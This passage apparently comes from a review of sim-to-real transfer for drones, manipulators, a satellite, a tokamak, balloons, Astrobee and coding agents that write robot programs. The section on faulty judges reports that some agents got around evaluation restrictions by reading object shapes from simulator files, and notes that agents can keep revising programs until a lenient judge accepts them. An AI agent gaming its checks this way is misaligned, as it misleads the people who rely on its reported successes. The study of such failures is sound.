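The human pilots had a week to practise on the track before these races, and Swift's lap-time data from that week and the races cover 483 laps.

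The team tested the value of the corrections only in simulation, where they compared Swift with a policy trained without corrections, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. All four completed the course when physics and sensing were ideal. When the simulator included realistic aerodynamics or sensing errors, only Swift could finish a lap. On the real track, however, the policy from step 1 had completed all three of its flights with motion-capture cameras supplying its position, so sensing was probably a large part of the remaining problem.

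### Later drone races

In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology won a drone racing competition in Abu Dhabi without motion-capture cameras. The organisers supplied the drones and banned outside positioning systems and precise measurement of the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, whose policy sends commands directly to the four motors 500 times a second. For most versions of the policy, the team varied the simulated drone's physical parameters by 40% to 50% during training, and the policies flew the real drone without any training on real data.

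The team needed many real flights to get the rest of the system working. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle shifted after crashes and repairs. Each time, the team flew the course with one of their safer policies and used the images to recalculate the angle. On the fastest turns, vibration and acceleration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g. Its readings became wildly wrong, and several drones crashed. The team changed the software to replace such readings with predictions from a physical model of the drone. With the policy that won the time trial, two of four flights without this change succeeded, and all three flights with it succeeded.

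They also trained several policies during the competition and raced the one with the fastest real lap against the human pilots. The transfer was zero-shot in the usual sense, but they used real flights to select the policy.

Simulation predicted a policy's speed more accurately than its chance of crashing. Bahnam and colleagues ran each policy through 100 simulated flights with varied physics. The average simulated completion times were close to the real ones, and every policy succeeded in roughly 90% of the simulated flights. On the real track, their most reliable policy succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, while the faster one that won the time trial succeeded in 5 of 7. They say the simulated crash rates were less useful because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the vision system.

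The drone won all three of its heats against human world champions. The published results omit the opponents' times in those heats and the drone's time in the final, so their speeds can't be compared directly. But the drone finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the two losing semi-finalists took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds when they raced each other.

Minchan Kim, a human pilot, won the next championship in January 2026. He and a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and failed to recover (DroneDJ, 2026). Most of Swift's losses also came from collisions. The institute's team had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, according to the news agency Bernama. *On Your Own* (2025), by researchers at the institute, lists reliable position estimates at extreme speeds and better sim-to-real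 transfer among the open problems in autonomous racing.

### Why handling objects is harder

Success rates are much lower when simulation-trained robots handle objects. Five studies from 2026, described in earlier sections, give these results:

| Study | Task | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hickok | Moving objects with a low-cost arm | 35% of 225 runs (64% for the best policy) |
| Jin and colleagues | Two-armed tasks such as stacking bowls | 38% (43% with reinforcement learning) |
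| Ranawaka and colleagues | Three harder tasks, including stacking dishes | 39% |
| Baik and Lee | Household tasks in a mock kitchen, a pantry and a home | 41% of 180 trials |
| Sato and colleagues | Block into bowl, two fruits onto plate | 67% of 60 trials |

Several of these policies started from models that had already learned from real robots, so the rates may overstate what simulation alone can do.

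In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee contrasts walking with handling objects. He quotes the robotics executive Brian Machado as saying that "the floor doesn't do anything". A floor is easy to simulate because it stays as it is when a robot steps on it. A hammer moves in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can lead the robot to learn a grip that fails in reality. Ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine are harder still, and Lee says we don't know how to simulate them accurately enough to train a robot.

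Lee illustrates this with a clip of a simulated hand holding a hammer awkwardly. The policy learned that poor technique inside the simulator, so the clip isn't evidence about transfer. Jin and colleagues provide better evidence, since their real robots did far worse at hitting a block with a hammer than at stacking bowls.

However, the explanation is too strong if taken literally. Chebotar and colleagues' robot learned to swing a peg on a rope into a hole, though only after the researchers had used data from real runs to correct the simulator. Kadokawa and colleagues' excavator usually removed buried objects, and OpenAI's robot hand could turn a block. All of these objects react to the robot. The air around a racing drone also reacts, and its effects are hard to model at high speed. Floors can react too, as the foam did under Shehata's humanoid.

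How much error a task tolerates seems to matter at least as much. If a hammer's head is 30 cm from the hand and the handle twists 3° more than it did in simulation, the head lands about 1.6 cm to the side, which is enough to miss a nail. The swing is too fast for the robot to correct. A foot that lands 1.6 cm off target on a flat floor usually makes no difference, and the next step can compensate. The excavator and rope tasks were also fairly tolerant, since a bucket does not need millimetre precision and a missed swing of the rope did no damage.

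Walking and flying robots also have the advantage of mainly controlling their own bodies, which stay the same from one task to the next and carry sensors that measure their motion directly. Engineers can measure the motors once and use the results in every later simulation. A robot that handles objects constantly encounters new masses, shapes and surfaces, and must often judge an object's motion from camera images alone.

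Lee concludes that companies will have to rely more on human demonstrations or on robots that learn after deployment, both of which are slower and more expensive than simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues' results support this, since their policies did better on the real robot when trained on real demonstrations than when trained on simulated ones. Real data from a single place can be too narrow, though. Baik and Lee's simulation-trained policy beat one fine-tuned on real demonstrations in both places where neither policy had trained.

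### Conditions that farm and warehouse robots meet

Customers use robots for months, in conditions that races and laboratory tests rarely include. Burro, a Philadelphia company, makes wheeled robots that carry, tow and mow on farms. In The Robot Report's *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (2026), Burro co-founder Vibhor Sood recalls that after a successful demonstration in 2018, the team wrongly believed they understood the problem.

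Sood describes how the same row of crops looks different at dawn, midday and dusk, in summer and winter, and in dust, rain and mud. Temperatures range from below freezing to 120 °F (49 °C). Leaves overhead make GPS unreliable, workers approach from unexpected angles, and sensors degrade with age. Sood's *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This* (2026), which draws on eight years of deployment data, also lists sensor interference and changing greenhouses among the conditions that no simulation predicted.

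Engineers can vary light, mud and temperature in a simulator, but only once they know that these matter. Sood argues that no amount of simulation can solve the problems these environments pose, and that only operating in them will.

Burro has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it owns a dataset that Sood says nobody else has. The article also gives no failure counts that readers could use to check it. Burro relies on simulation too. In a June 2026 press release, it says it developed and validated the software of a new robot, the Grande 44, in a physics simulator supplied with data from more than a million hours of operation. Sood says in the release that this makes the robot ready for the toughest jobs "on day one". The Robot Report (2026) wrote at the time that deliveries had not begun, so no customer had yet tested that claim.

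The two positions are compatible if engineers first use field data to identify which conditions matter and then rehearse those conditions in simulation. This approach works much better for the company's second robot than for its first.

Warehouse engineers describe a similar limit indoors. In *What Does It Actually Take to Trust a Robot in Production?*, a report of a panel discussion published by the data software company Encord, they say that a simulation never exactly matches a particular site. Layout, lighting, traffic and machinery differ between buildings, and the drawings available during planning show little more than a floor plan. One team now scans real buildings and loads the scans into its simulator, which narrows the gap. Someone has to visit the site to scan it, but the robot doesn't have to attempt its task there first.

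### Reliability over many runs and success on the first

Field records are good evidence of how reliable a robot has become. Forty-three flights show much more about a racing policy than one win does, and a fleet that works through several winters has problems that take too long to appear in any laboratory test.

A robot's overall success rate is poor evidence of how its first run went. Suppose a robot fails its first five runs, its engineers fix the cause, and it then succeeds in 99% of the next 995. Its overall success rate is 98.5%, but another robot could have the same rate after succeeding on its first run. A company that counts runs only from its commercial launch would also leave out any failures before then.

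Some first runs happen in the field. Burro's software has a first run at each new farm, and the shared network had one on each of Figure's ten humanoids. If companies published how often those runs succeeded, engineers could estimate how well a policy transfers to another site or another copy of the same machine. The success rates would still be of little use for predicting performance on a new type of machine, because earlier copies have already exposed the main faults in the existing design.

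Competitions could provide some of the missing data. The 2026 AI Grand Prix, a contest for autonomous drones, scheduled a virtual qualifying round, then a physical one in California in September and a final in Ohio in November. Comparing each team's virtual result with its first physical flight would test transfer directly if the organisers recorded how much the team had practised on real drones in between.

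O'Shei (2026) complains in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* that published laboratory results often include only the successful grasps. The post describes RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face that offers access to more than 100 robots in 140 environments. Its partners plan to provide 10,000 hours of testing and to publish every run, including failures. If they also publish the runs in order, readers could see how each policy did on its first attempt, although its developers may have practised on similar robots elsewhere.

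## First runs on machines that could not be practised on

Engineers cannot bring a satellite back to the laboratory to practise with a new policy, so the policy first runs in orbit, where a serious mistake can end the mission. A few teams have run simulation-trained policies under such conditions, or on machines that are expensive to practise on. These cases come close to a first real attempt, although the teams had more real data than "trained only in simulation" suggests.

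### A satellite that turned to a new direction

InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin, reached orbit in January 2025. It has three reaction wheels. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite turns the other way. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that controls these wheels. Once a second, the policy receives the satellite's pointing error, rotation rates and wheel speeds, among other readings, and outputs a torque for each wheel.

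The team trained the policy entirely in simulation, varying the orbit and the satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to turning about each axis), the latter by up to 15% either way. But the simulator relied on component data from real measurements. The team recorded sensor noise on a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber. After launch, they used data from orbit to recalibrate the gyroscopes and refine their estimates of the moments of inertia, which changed by at most 2.5%. The satellite was also unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field twisted it, and they used its electromagnets to cancel part of the effect.

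The policy performed its first manoeuvre in orbit on 30 October 2025. It had to turn the satellite by about 149°, starting from a slow tumble of 3° per second. After 114 seconds the error was below 1° on every axis, and it stayed below 0.7° for the remaining 276 seconds that the team analysed.

The simulator had left out several things that the team met on this run or later ones:

- After being off, each wheel could ignore commands for a random time, up to about 20 seconds.
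- Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes stopped responding for several seconds.
- The measured speed of a wheel could jump by 185 revolutions per minute (rpm) when the wheel itself had not changed speed.
- On the first run, safety limits held the wheels' acceleration to about a seventh of what the policy could use in training.

Feedback corrected these errors because an unresponsive wheel does no lasting damage. The satellite keeps turning, and a second later the policy receives the new pointing error and responds to it. In a manoeuvre on 13 December, the satellite was already turning at 6° per second when the wheels failed to respond at first. At that rate it would turn about 120° in twenty seconds, yet it settled 58 seconds after the start. A list of torques computed beforehand in the simulator would have failed, because the wheels would have missed the first commands.

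The faults did slow the satellite's turns. The seven turns it made on 17 December took 66 seconds on average, compared with 34 seconds in simulation. All seven ended within 1° in both settings, so there was no gap in the policy's success rate.

### What protected the attempt

Djebko and colleagues added a monitoring program, the Safety Cage, that ran alongside the policy and would switch it off if, for example, the satellite turned faster than 20° per second, which could strain its antennas. The satellite would then drift without commanding its wheels. This is harmless because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and gathers enough power while tumbling. The Safety Cage never had to intervene.

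Limits on wheel speed also made a dangerous spin less likely. If the satellite and a wheel start at rest, conservation of angular momentum gives the satellite's rotation rate:

$$\omega_{\text{sat}} = \frac{I_{\text{wheel}}}{I_{\text{sat}}}\,\omega_{\text{wheel}}$$

Here $I$ is the moment of inertia and $\omega$ the rotation rate. On the first run, the speed limits were 1,000 rpm for two wheels and 500 rpm for the third. A wheel at its limit would, on its own, turn the satellite at about 8° per second around either of the first two axes and 17° per second around the third. Even a bad policy would therefore have had trouble reaching 20° per second.

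The task was also easier than pointing at a star or a ground station. The satellite measured its direction only relative to where it started, by adding up gyroscope readings, so some errors would not appear in its own data. For example, a constant gyroscope error of 0.01° per second would make the satellite drift by almost 4° during the first test without being detected. The team also left out a part of the original policy that used the electromagnets to slow the wheels. That would have taken more than 2,000 seconds, and the satellite was in radio contact for at most 12 minutes at a time.

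After the first tests, Djebko and colleagues retrained the policy with the new safety limits, faster starting rotations and larger magnetic disturbances. They left the wheel faults out of the simulator to see whether the policy could handle them without training on them. The December results come from this retrained policy, so only the October manoeuvre shows how the original policy performed on its first attempt.

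The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) says the demonstration shows that AI can work reliably in safety-critical space missions. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the team arranged it so that a failure would do little harm.

### Plasma in a fusion experiment

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) describe policies for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A policy reads the magnetic sensors ten thousand times a second and sets the voltages of 19 coils each time.

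The plasma can be very unstable. In one experiment, an uncorrected vertical displacement would have grown at a rate of about 1,400 per second, enough to go from 1 mm to 10 cm in just over 3 milliseconds. The policy could act about 33 times in that period, and it kept the plasma in place.

The team used a lot of real data before these runs. They measured the delays and noise of TCV's sensors and power supplies, and took the range for each uncertain plasma property from earlier experiments. They started each simulated episode from a reconstruction of a real plasma state, and penalized policies for entering states where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. On the real machine, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the policy after about 0.09 seconds.

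The policies then worked without further training. In the basic demonstration, the typical error was 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes (kA) in its current, against goals of 2 cm and 5 kA. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. The team had never trained the policy on real data from such a configuration, but the simulator's equations still applied.

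These were selected demonstrations rather than a complete log, so they don't give a success rate for first runs. In *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Felici (2022) recalls that the team needed randomization to bridge the gap to the real machine and some trial and error to design the reward. For the experiment with extra heating, the team first ran the same policy on TCV without the heating.

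Later work shows some limits of the approach. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) lists limited accuracy, persistent small errors and long training time as drawbacks of the first policies, and reports improved policies. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), on another tokamak, found that a policy works robustly within the range of conditions varied in training, and can still run outside that range, but less precisely.

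### A record that includes the failures

*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) reports every run, or shot, of a related experiment. The researchers wanted to shut down a high-performance plasma without a disruption, a sudden loss of control that can damage larger machines. Their simulator combined physics equations with neural networks trained on 311 earlier shutdowns, only five of them from high-performance plasmas. They used reinforcement learning in the simulator to plan each shutdown in advance, and TCV's conventional controllers carried out the plan.

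| Shot | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reached the target current and energy, then disrupted; poor control of the plasma's shape |
| 2 and 3 | Used to track down an old software fault behind the poor control |
| 4 | Disrupted when the plasma became vertically unstable |
| 5 | Ended at low current and energy |
| 6 and 7 | Ended successfully |
| 8 and 9 | Ended successfully with about 20% more current |

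The fourth plan would have been stable if the machine had followed it exactly. But a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the instability grow about ten times faster. The team then added such errors to the simulator, and the new plans left a larger margin for them. In shot 6, a similar error in the gap had almost no effect on stability.

Shots 8 and 9 are the best test of a first attempt, because TCV had no earlier shutdown data for that plasma. Shot 8 lost some of its heating and developed an instability that the simulator left out, but it still ended safely. However, both plans benefited from the failures at the lower current, since shots 1 to 4 led to the software fix and the wider training.

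### Balloons in the stratosphere

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons to provide internet access. A balloon can only rise or sink, so it has to find a height where the wind blows the right way. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy trained to keep balloons near a chosen place, using historical weather data with random noise added to the winds. Axios gives a short account in *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020).

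Loon's fleet had flown about a million hours, and the company had its own simulator, by the time it first tested a reinforcement learning policy on a balloon, over Peru in July 2019. In that test, described in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), one balloon used the policy and a second, nearby, used Loon's existing software. The first balloon stayed closer to the target throughout, without human help.

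One pair of balloons is weak evidence that the policy was better, since the two may have met different winds, but it is stronger evidence that the policy worked at all. A later version flew several balloons over the Pacific for 39 days, totalling nearly 3,000 flight hours. It stayed within 50 km of the target more often than the existing software and used less power. Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer, had helped build the existing software.

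### A flying robot on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 cm wide, that flies inside the International Space Station using fans. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025), Stewart, Chapin and colleagues trained a policy to move it to a given position. They made the task harder in 22 stages, with longer moves, larger turns and more variation in the robot's mass. In simulation, the policy got within 10 cm and 20° of the goal in 92% of trials. A policy trained without the stages did so in less than 10%.

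This team could practise on real hardware, though not in weightlessness. NASA has an identical Astrobee on the ground that floats on a cushion of air over a granite table, where it can slide and turn but cannot rise or tilt. Under the policy's control, the robot drifted sideways there but stayed within the permitted error.

The flight, on 27 May 2025, lasted about seven minutes. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) lists eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked, turned, moved and approached its dock, but the first docking attempt failed. When the position error grew too large, the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator started a second attempt, which succeeded.

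The team suspects that the robot misjudged its position, but the data are inconclusive. The flight showed that the policy could do the job, though less accurately than the standard controller.

### Conditions the successes share

Four conditions seem to have helped, and they hold to different degrees in each case:

| Machine | Known physics | Time between corrections | Slack in the goal | If the run goes wrong |
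|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube | Rotation yes, wheel faults no | 1 second | 1° (the satellite's main mission needed only 17°) | Policy off, harmless tumbling |
| TCV | Magnetic forces yes, plasma interior partly | 0.0001 seconds | 2 cm and 5 kA | Plasma lost, machine usable |
| Loon | Balloon yes, winds partly | About a minute | 50 km | Balloon drifts off and can return |
| Astrobee | Free flight yes | 0.016 seconds in training | 10 cm and 20° | Standard controller holds position |

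All four simulators used well-tested equations, but each had important unknowns. The winds and the conditions inside the plasma varied within ranges that engineers could estimate from past data. InnoCube succeeded despite wheel faults that its simulator did not model, so complete knowledge isn't necessary. Only docking involved contact between solid objects, the usual source of simulator error. Success is still possible with contact, since Hwangbo and colleagues' ANYmal robot got up from the ground on its first attempt.

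The time between feedback corrections ranges from a ten-thousandth of a second to about a minute. How short it needs to be depends on how far an error can grow between corrections. One correction per second is enough for a slowly turning satellite but too slow for an unstable plasma. Fast feedback alone isn't sufficient, as the broken wheel on Xu and Tran's cart shows.

The goal allowed some error in every case, and Astrobee relied on this most. Its policy overshot, undershot and drifted, but it passed because the limits were generous. This leeway was partly the teams' doing, since they chose which tasks to try first.

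A safe way to stop makes a failure survivable but does not make success more likely. Operators rarely allow an experiment on an expensive machine without one, so nearly every published case would probably include one even if it had no effect on the outcome. Astrobee is the only one of the four known to have needed it. Degrave and colleagues advise adding such protection on any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, because their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions.

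The cases also share a fifth condition, which is that every machine had already run under a conventional controller. Engineers knew that the motors, sensors and software worked, and they had data from normal operation. These successes are therefore weaker evidence about how the approach would work on a new machine whose first controller comes from a simulator.

### Few cases, and probably the better ones

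Only InnoCube and the Peru balloon give a clear result for a policy's first run on the real machine without a hardware rehearsal. Both succeeded, but two successes in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22%. Even this bound holds only if the two are a fair sample of all such attempts.

The published first runs are probably not representative of all attempts. A team has more reason to publish a world first than a test in which the satellite tumbled until someone switched off the policy. Some attempts also end before the first run. Djebko and colleagues mention an earlier project, HOPAS, that planned to test a learned controller on a European Space Agency satellite, but full control by the AI never got beyond simulation and ground tests. If operators tend to cancel the riskiest attempts, the ones that go ahead will succeed more often than the method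 would in general.

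## AI agents that test a robot program in simulation and then run it

In the cases described so far, people built the simulator, judged the results and decided when a policy was ready for the real machine. In several systems from 2026, a coding agent does much of this work. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and repairs programs with little human help. The policy it writes is usually ordinary code rather than a neural network trained for the task. The code calls ready-made functions, for example to find a cup in a camera image or to move the gripper to a position. The agent can therefore repair one part of a policy without retraining the rest.

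### From a video to a program

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RSR*, describe a complete version of this process. They tested it on 18 tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls and closing a drawer, with two types of robot arm. It has six steps:

1. A person films the workspace with a slowly circling camera and describes the task in words.
2. An agent rebuilds the scene in simulation and keeps editing it until its depth and colours are close enough to those in four frames of the video.
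3. Another agent checks the physics. It runs the scene for a few seconds to see whether anything falls or rolls away, and tests whether two simulated pads can grip and lift an object.
4. A coding agent writes a program for the task and runs it in the simulator. If the program fails, the agent receives the error messages, the results of each action and recent images. It can then continue from that point, reset the scene or rewrite the program.
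5. The agent repeats step 4 under harder conditions. At first the program receives the exact positions of the objects. Then it has to find them with simulated cameras, and finally the simulator also varies the objects' positions, the camera calibration and the arm's movements.
6. The program moves to the real robot, along with the agent's notes on what worked. It has to locate every object again with the real cameras, and a safety program blocks movements outside set limits.

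The physics check in step 3 can reveal an implausible scene, but it can't show that the simulation matches reality. The agent has to guess the objects' weight and friction from their appearance. The rebuilt scenes also had an average depth error of 8 cm. The program locates the objects again, which matters because it could easily miss a cup if it reused coordinates from the simulation.

### How an agent turns a failure into a repair

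Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSkill*, followed the repairs to one program closely. In simulation, a two-armed robot had to put a tape measure, a hammer, a wrench and a pair of pliers into matching slots in a box. The agent tested these versions on the same 40 layouts:

| Version | Main change | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Looks again if a tool's outline is cut off | 20 |
| 7 | Grasps the tools at different points | 24 |
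| 10 | Checks each tool after releasing it, and picks it up again if it is out of place | 33 |
| 11 | Stops lowering the pliers on contact | 26 |
| 12 | Also presses the pliers down by a fixed distance | 27 |
| 13 | Measures whether a tool is tilted | 35 |
| 14 | Presses down the raised side | 37 |
| 15 | Holds tools at a steadier angle and allows a second press | 38 |

Versions 11 and 12 were meant to fix a problem with the pliers but made the whole task less reliable, so the agent went back to version 10. It then found that the tape measure could lean against the rim of its slot, and that picking it up and putting it back the same way could preserve the tilt. In one run of version 15, pressing the raised side reduced the tilt from about 28° to 1°. Simulation makes it practical to test the whole task after every small change. Sun and colleagues ran more than 10,000 episodes across ten simulated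 tasks.

An agent may repair a program without understanding why it failed. Li and colleagues' survey of AI-written robot programs describes two experiments with contrasting results. In one, an agent's revised programs succeeded in 15% of tests on new layouts when the agent received only basic outcome reports, and in 54% when it also received video and joint movements. In the other, Aphale and Singh found that a small language model given fixed advice for each type of failure recovered from 85% of its failures within five retries, compared with 68% when it simply tried again. Advice meant for a different type of failure worked just as well, at 86%. If a repair works in the simulator for reasons unrelated to the original problem, there is less reason to expect it to work on the robot.

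### Results on real robots

Three studies report how such programs did on real robots. The third is by Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, whose agent also practises briefly on the real robot. The studies differ in how much real experience came before the tests and in what could change during a test:

| System | Real data before the tests | During a test | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
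|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic RSR, Li and colleagues | Video of the workspace | Program version fixed, but an agent can order retries | 10 of 18 tasks | 8 of those 10 tasks |
| ReSkill, Sun and colleagues | One demonstration per task by a person steering the robot | Program frozen, with built-in retries | 72 of 80 trials | 62 of 80 trials |
| SimEX, Hu and colleagues | Five trials per task | Function library frozen, new program for each trial | Not measured on the same three tasks | 26 of 30 trials |

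In Agentic RSR, success in simulation carried over to the robot in eight of ten tasks. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 44% to 97%. Some of the eight successes may also have taken more than one attempt. The program's version stayed fixed, but OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could look at the results during the task and decide to continue, retry or recover. Li and colleagues count completed tasks, so a task that took several grasps counts the same as one that succeeded on the first.

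ReSkill comes closer to testing first attempts. Sun and colleagues froze each program before its ten real-world trials and ran no language model during the trials. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in or reset the scene, or if time ran out. The program could still retry a grasp after detecting that the gripper was empty, but a retry helps only if the missed grasp did no harm.

The program stayed the same and people reset the scene before every trial, so the first trial should have been about as likely to succeed as the tenth. The overall success rate of 78% is therefore also a rough estimate for first attempts at these tasks, provided nobody had adjusted the programs on the robot beforehand. Most of the tasks, such as putting an apple in a bowl, were forgiving.

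On every task, the robot succeeded one or two fewer times out of ten in reality than in simulation. Of the 18 real-world failures, eight happened during contact, for example when a brush lost the block it was sweeping or a block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. Six were perception errors caused by reflections or objects hiding each other. In the other four, the program moved to the next step too early or too late.

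SimEX uses real trials to correct both its programs and its simulator. The agent first spends a long period in simulation, where it invents tasks, finds out which ones it can't do and improves a library of functions and notes. It then attempts the chosen task five times on the real robot, which takes about ten minutes in total. After each attempt, it replays the same program in the simulator and corrects the simulator until the replay reproduces the relevant behaviour. It then tests several possible repairs to the program in the corrected simulator before choosing what to try next on the robot.

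Hu and colleagues then froze the library and had a language model write a new program for each test. The robot put four plates in a container in all ten trials, folded a towel in eight of ten, and scanned and stowed two objects in eight of ten. A comparison method that relied on simulation alone succeeded in 2 of 30 trials, but because it was a different method, the comparison does not show how much the ten minutes helped.

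The effect of the early attempts is clearer in experiments where a second simulator stood in for the real robot. On barcode-scanning tasks, the library that the agent had developed in the first simulator almost never succeeded at first, but its success rate rose sharply after one attempt and repair. With five attempts, the full method succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 58% when the agent did not test its repairs in the first simulator.

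Two other studies used simulation to prepare for learning on the robot. *ASPIRE* (2026) gave an agent skills learned in simulation with a different robot. These skills raised its success at lifting a soda can from 65% to 95%, but the agent still had to adapt its programs through real trials. In *RoboBridge* (2026), skills from simulation improved real performance immediately, and ten practice episodes on the robot improved it further.

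### An endoscope controller that failed every time

*EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that looked sound but missed a dangerous fault. The robot had to push the tip of an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, through a 10 mm hole in a silicone model. The coding agent had no recordings of this task, only of two related ones: steering an endoscope towards a target and moving one through a model colon.

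The researchers suggested aligning the endoscope first and then advancing it. The agent wrote a controller that pushed forward after four consecutive predictions that little bending was needed. When the agent replayed the recordings through this controller, it issued the forward command more often when the endoscope was well aligned, as intended.

On the real robot, the controller completed none of 16 insertions, and the operator had to use the emergency stop every time. The endoscope typically lunged forward 0.15 seconds after the start. The controller ran at 20 steps a second, so it could have made at most about four predictions by then. It had no rule for stopping on contact.

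This replay used recorded data, in which the images stay the same whatever the controller commands, so it could not show what a lunge would do. A physics simulator would have moved the endoscope and might have exposed the problem, even with inaccurate contact forces. The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on replay alone, but weaker evidence against testing in simulation.

Ng and colleagues found another sign that scores on recordings can be misleading. A rule that ignored the camera and repeated the previous recorded action predicted the next action more accurately than their controllers did.

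The agent then developed a different controller, and later versions learned from real successes and failures. Over four versions, successes rose from 2 to 8, 14 and then 17 out of 21. The researchers also changed the instructions and motor settings along the way, so the improvement did not come from the failure data alone. The failures were acceptable because the target was a piece of silicone.

### When the judge is wrong

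An agent also needs a way to tell whether each simulated run succeeded. In a simulator, this is often a short program that checks the exact positions of the objects, but the program's definition of success can be wrong.

Li and colleagues' survey summarizes an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026. The audit found 22 bugs and four design limitations. One checker counted a bottle that the robot had knocked off the table as placed in a bin. Other bugs affected the instructions or the starting positions. After the auditors made corrections, one method's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last place to first.

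Checkers can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examined three benchmarks and found 40 defects that can make a failed attempt count as a success. For example, some checkers read the command sent to the gripper instead of the state of its fingers. The errors tended to inflate success rates in the RoboCasa365 benchmark but lower them in RoboDojo, which supplied the simulated tool-storage task in the ReSkill study.

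Faulty simulated physics can make even a correct checker's results misleading. Zhou and colleagues, who traced flying cans to false contacts, also found that some objects in the RoboLab benchmark stuck to an open gripper or passed through it. An agent could respond to such a failure by rewriting a correct program.

An agent that writes its own checks can build the same misunderstanding of the task into both the program and the checks. In a late stage of the tool-storage work, 24 of 26 failed episodes had passed all of the program's own checks. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save code and notes for later tasks, using 330 simulated and five physical tasks, and found that agents can pass on mistaken beliefs this way. A separate judge determines the final scores in simulation and ignores any success that a program claims. Some agents still got around the restrictions,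 for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

On a real robot, the judge may have only camera images. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), mentioned earlier, tested 13 automatic judges on 2,197 attempts by real and simulated robots. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures). The judges did very well when an object's visible movement showed whether the attempt had succeeded. When success depended on contact, they did little better than guessing, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact.

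How far to trust a declared success also depends on how often the program really succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $s$ the share of successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The chance that an accepted attempt really succeeded is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures:

| Judge's accuracy | Half of attempts succeed | One in ten attempts succeeds |
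|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 77% of accepted attempts are real successes | 27% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 14% |

The same judge is therefore much less reliable on a hard task. If only about 3% of attempts succeeded, then even with an accuracy of 0.77, about nine in ten of the attempts it labelled as successes would be failures.

Repeated repair makes the problem worse because the agent can keep changing the program until the judge accepts it. If five faulty versions each have an independent 23% chance of acceptance, there is a 73% chance that at least one will pass. Looking more closely before declaring success can help. The same survey describes simulated tests of a flying robot with an arm, in which false declarations of success fell from 25 to 5 in 60 trials when the agent could write extra programs to move the camera or probe a suspected cause of failure.

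### Information and retries that only a simulator provides

A test in simulation can also be too easy because it includes help that the real robot will not have. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that the model's scores on established robot benchmarks depended heavily on such help, rising when the model had access to the benchmark's demonstrations and when it had extra steps in which failures carried no penalty. On a real robot, someone has to record the demonstrations, and a failed step can break something.

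Accurate measurements of the scene can matter just as much. In the simulated tool-storage task, one of Sun and colleagues' programs succeeded in 41 of 47 episodes with accurate depth readings, while another succeeded in 2 of 32 with less accurate ones. The two programs were developed separately, so depth accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

Practice on the real robot can also be too easy if the agent sets up its own practice. In the SEAR study, agents practised each task on a real two-armed robot for up to 12 hours, then were tested on new scenes that a person had set up. Wang and colleagues found that the agents succeeded more often in practice than on the new scenes.

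In the new scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with frozen programs and 88% when it chose each command live, which let it respond to what had just happened. A typical episode took 12.8 minutes with live control, instead of 3.8. Live control also requires a task that can wait for the next command. In tests that Sun and colleagues cite, a call to GPT-6 Astra took 12 to 19 seconds on average, far too long to stop an endoscope that lunges after 0.15 seconds.

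## The dispute over whether an AI could rehearse and succeed first time

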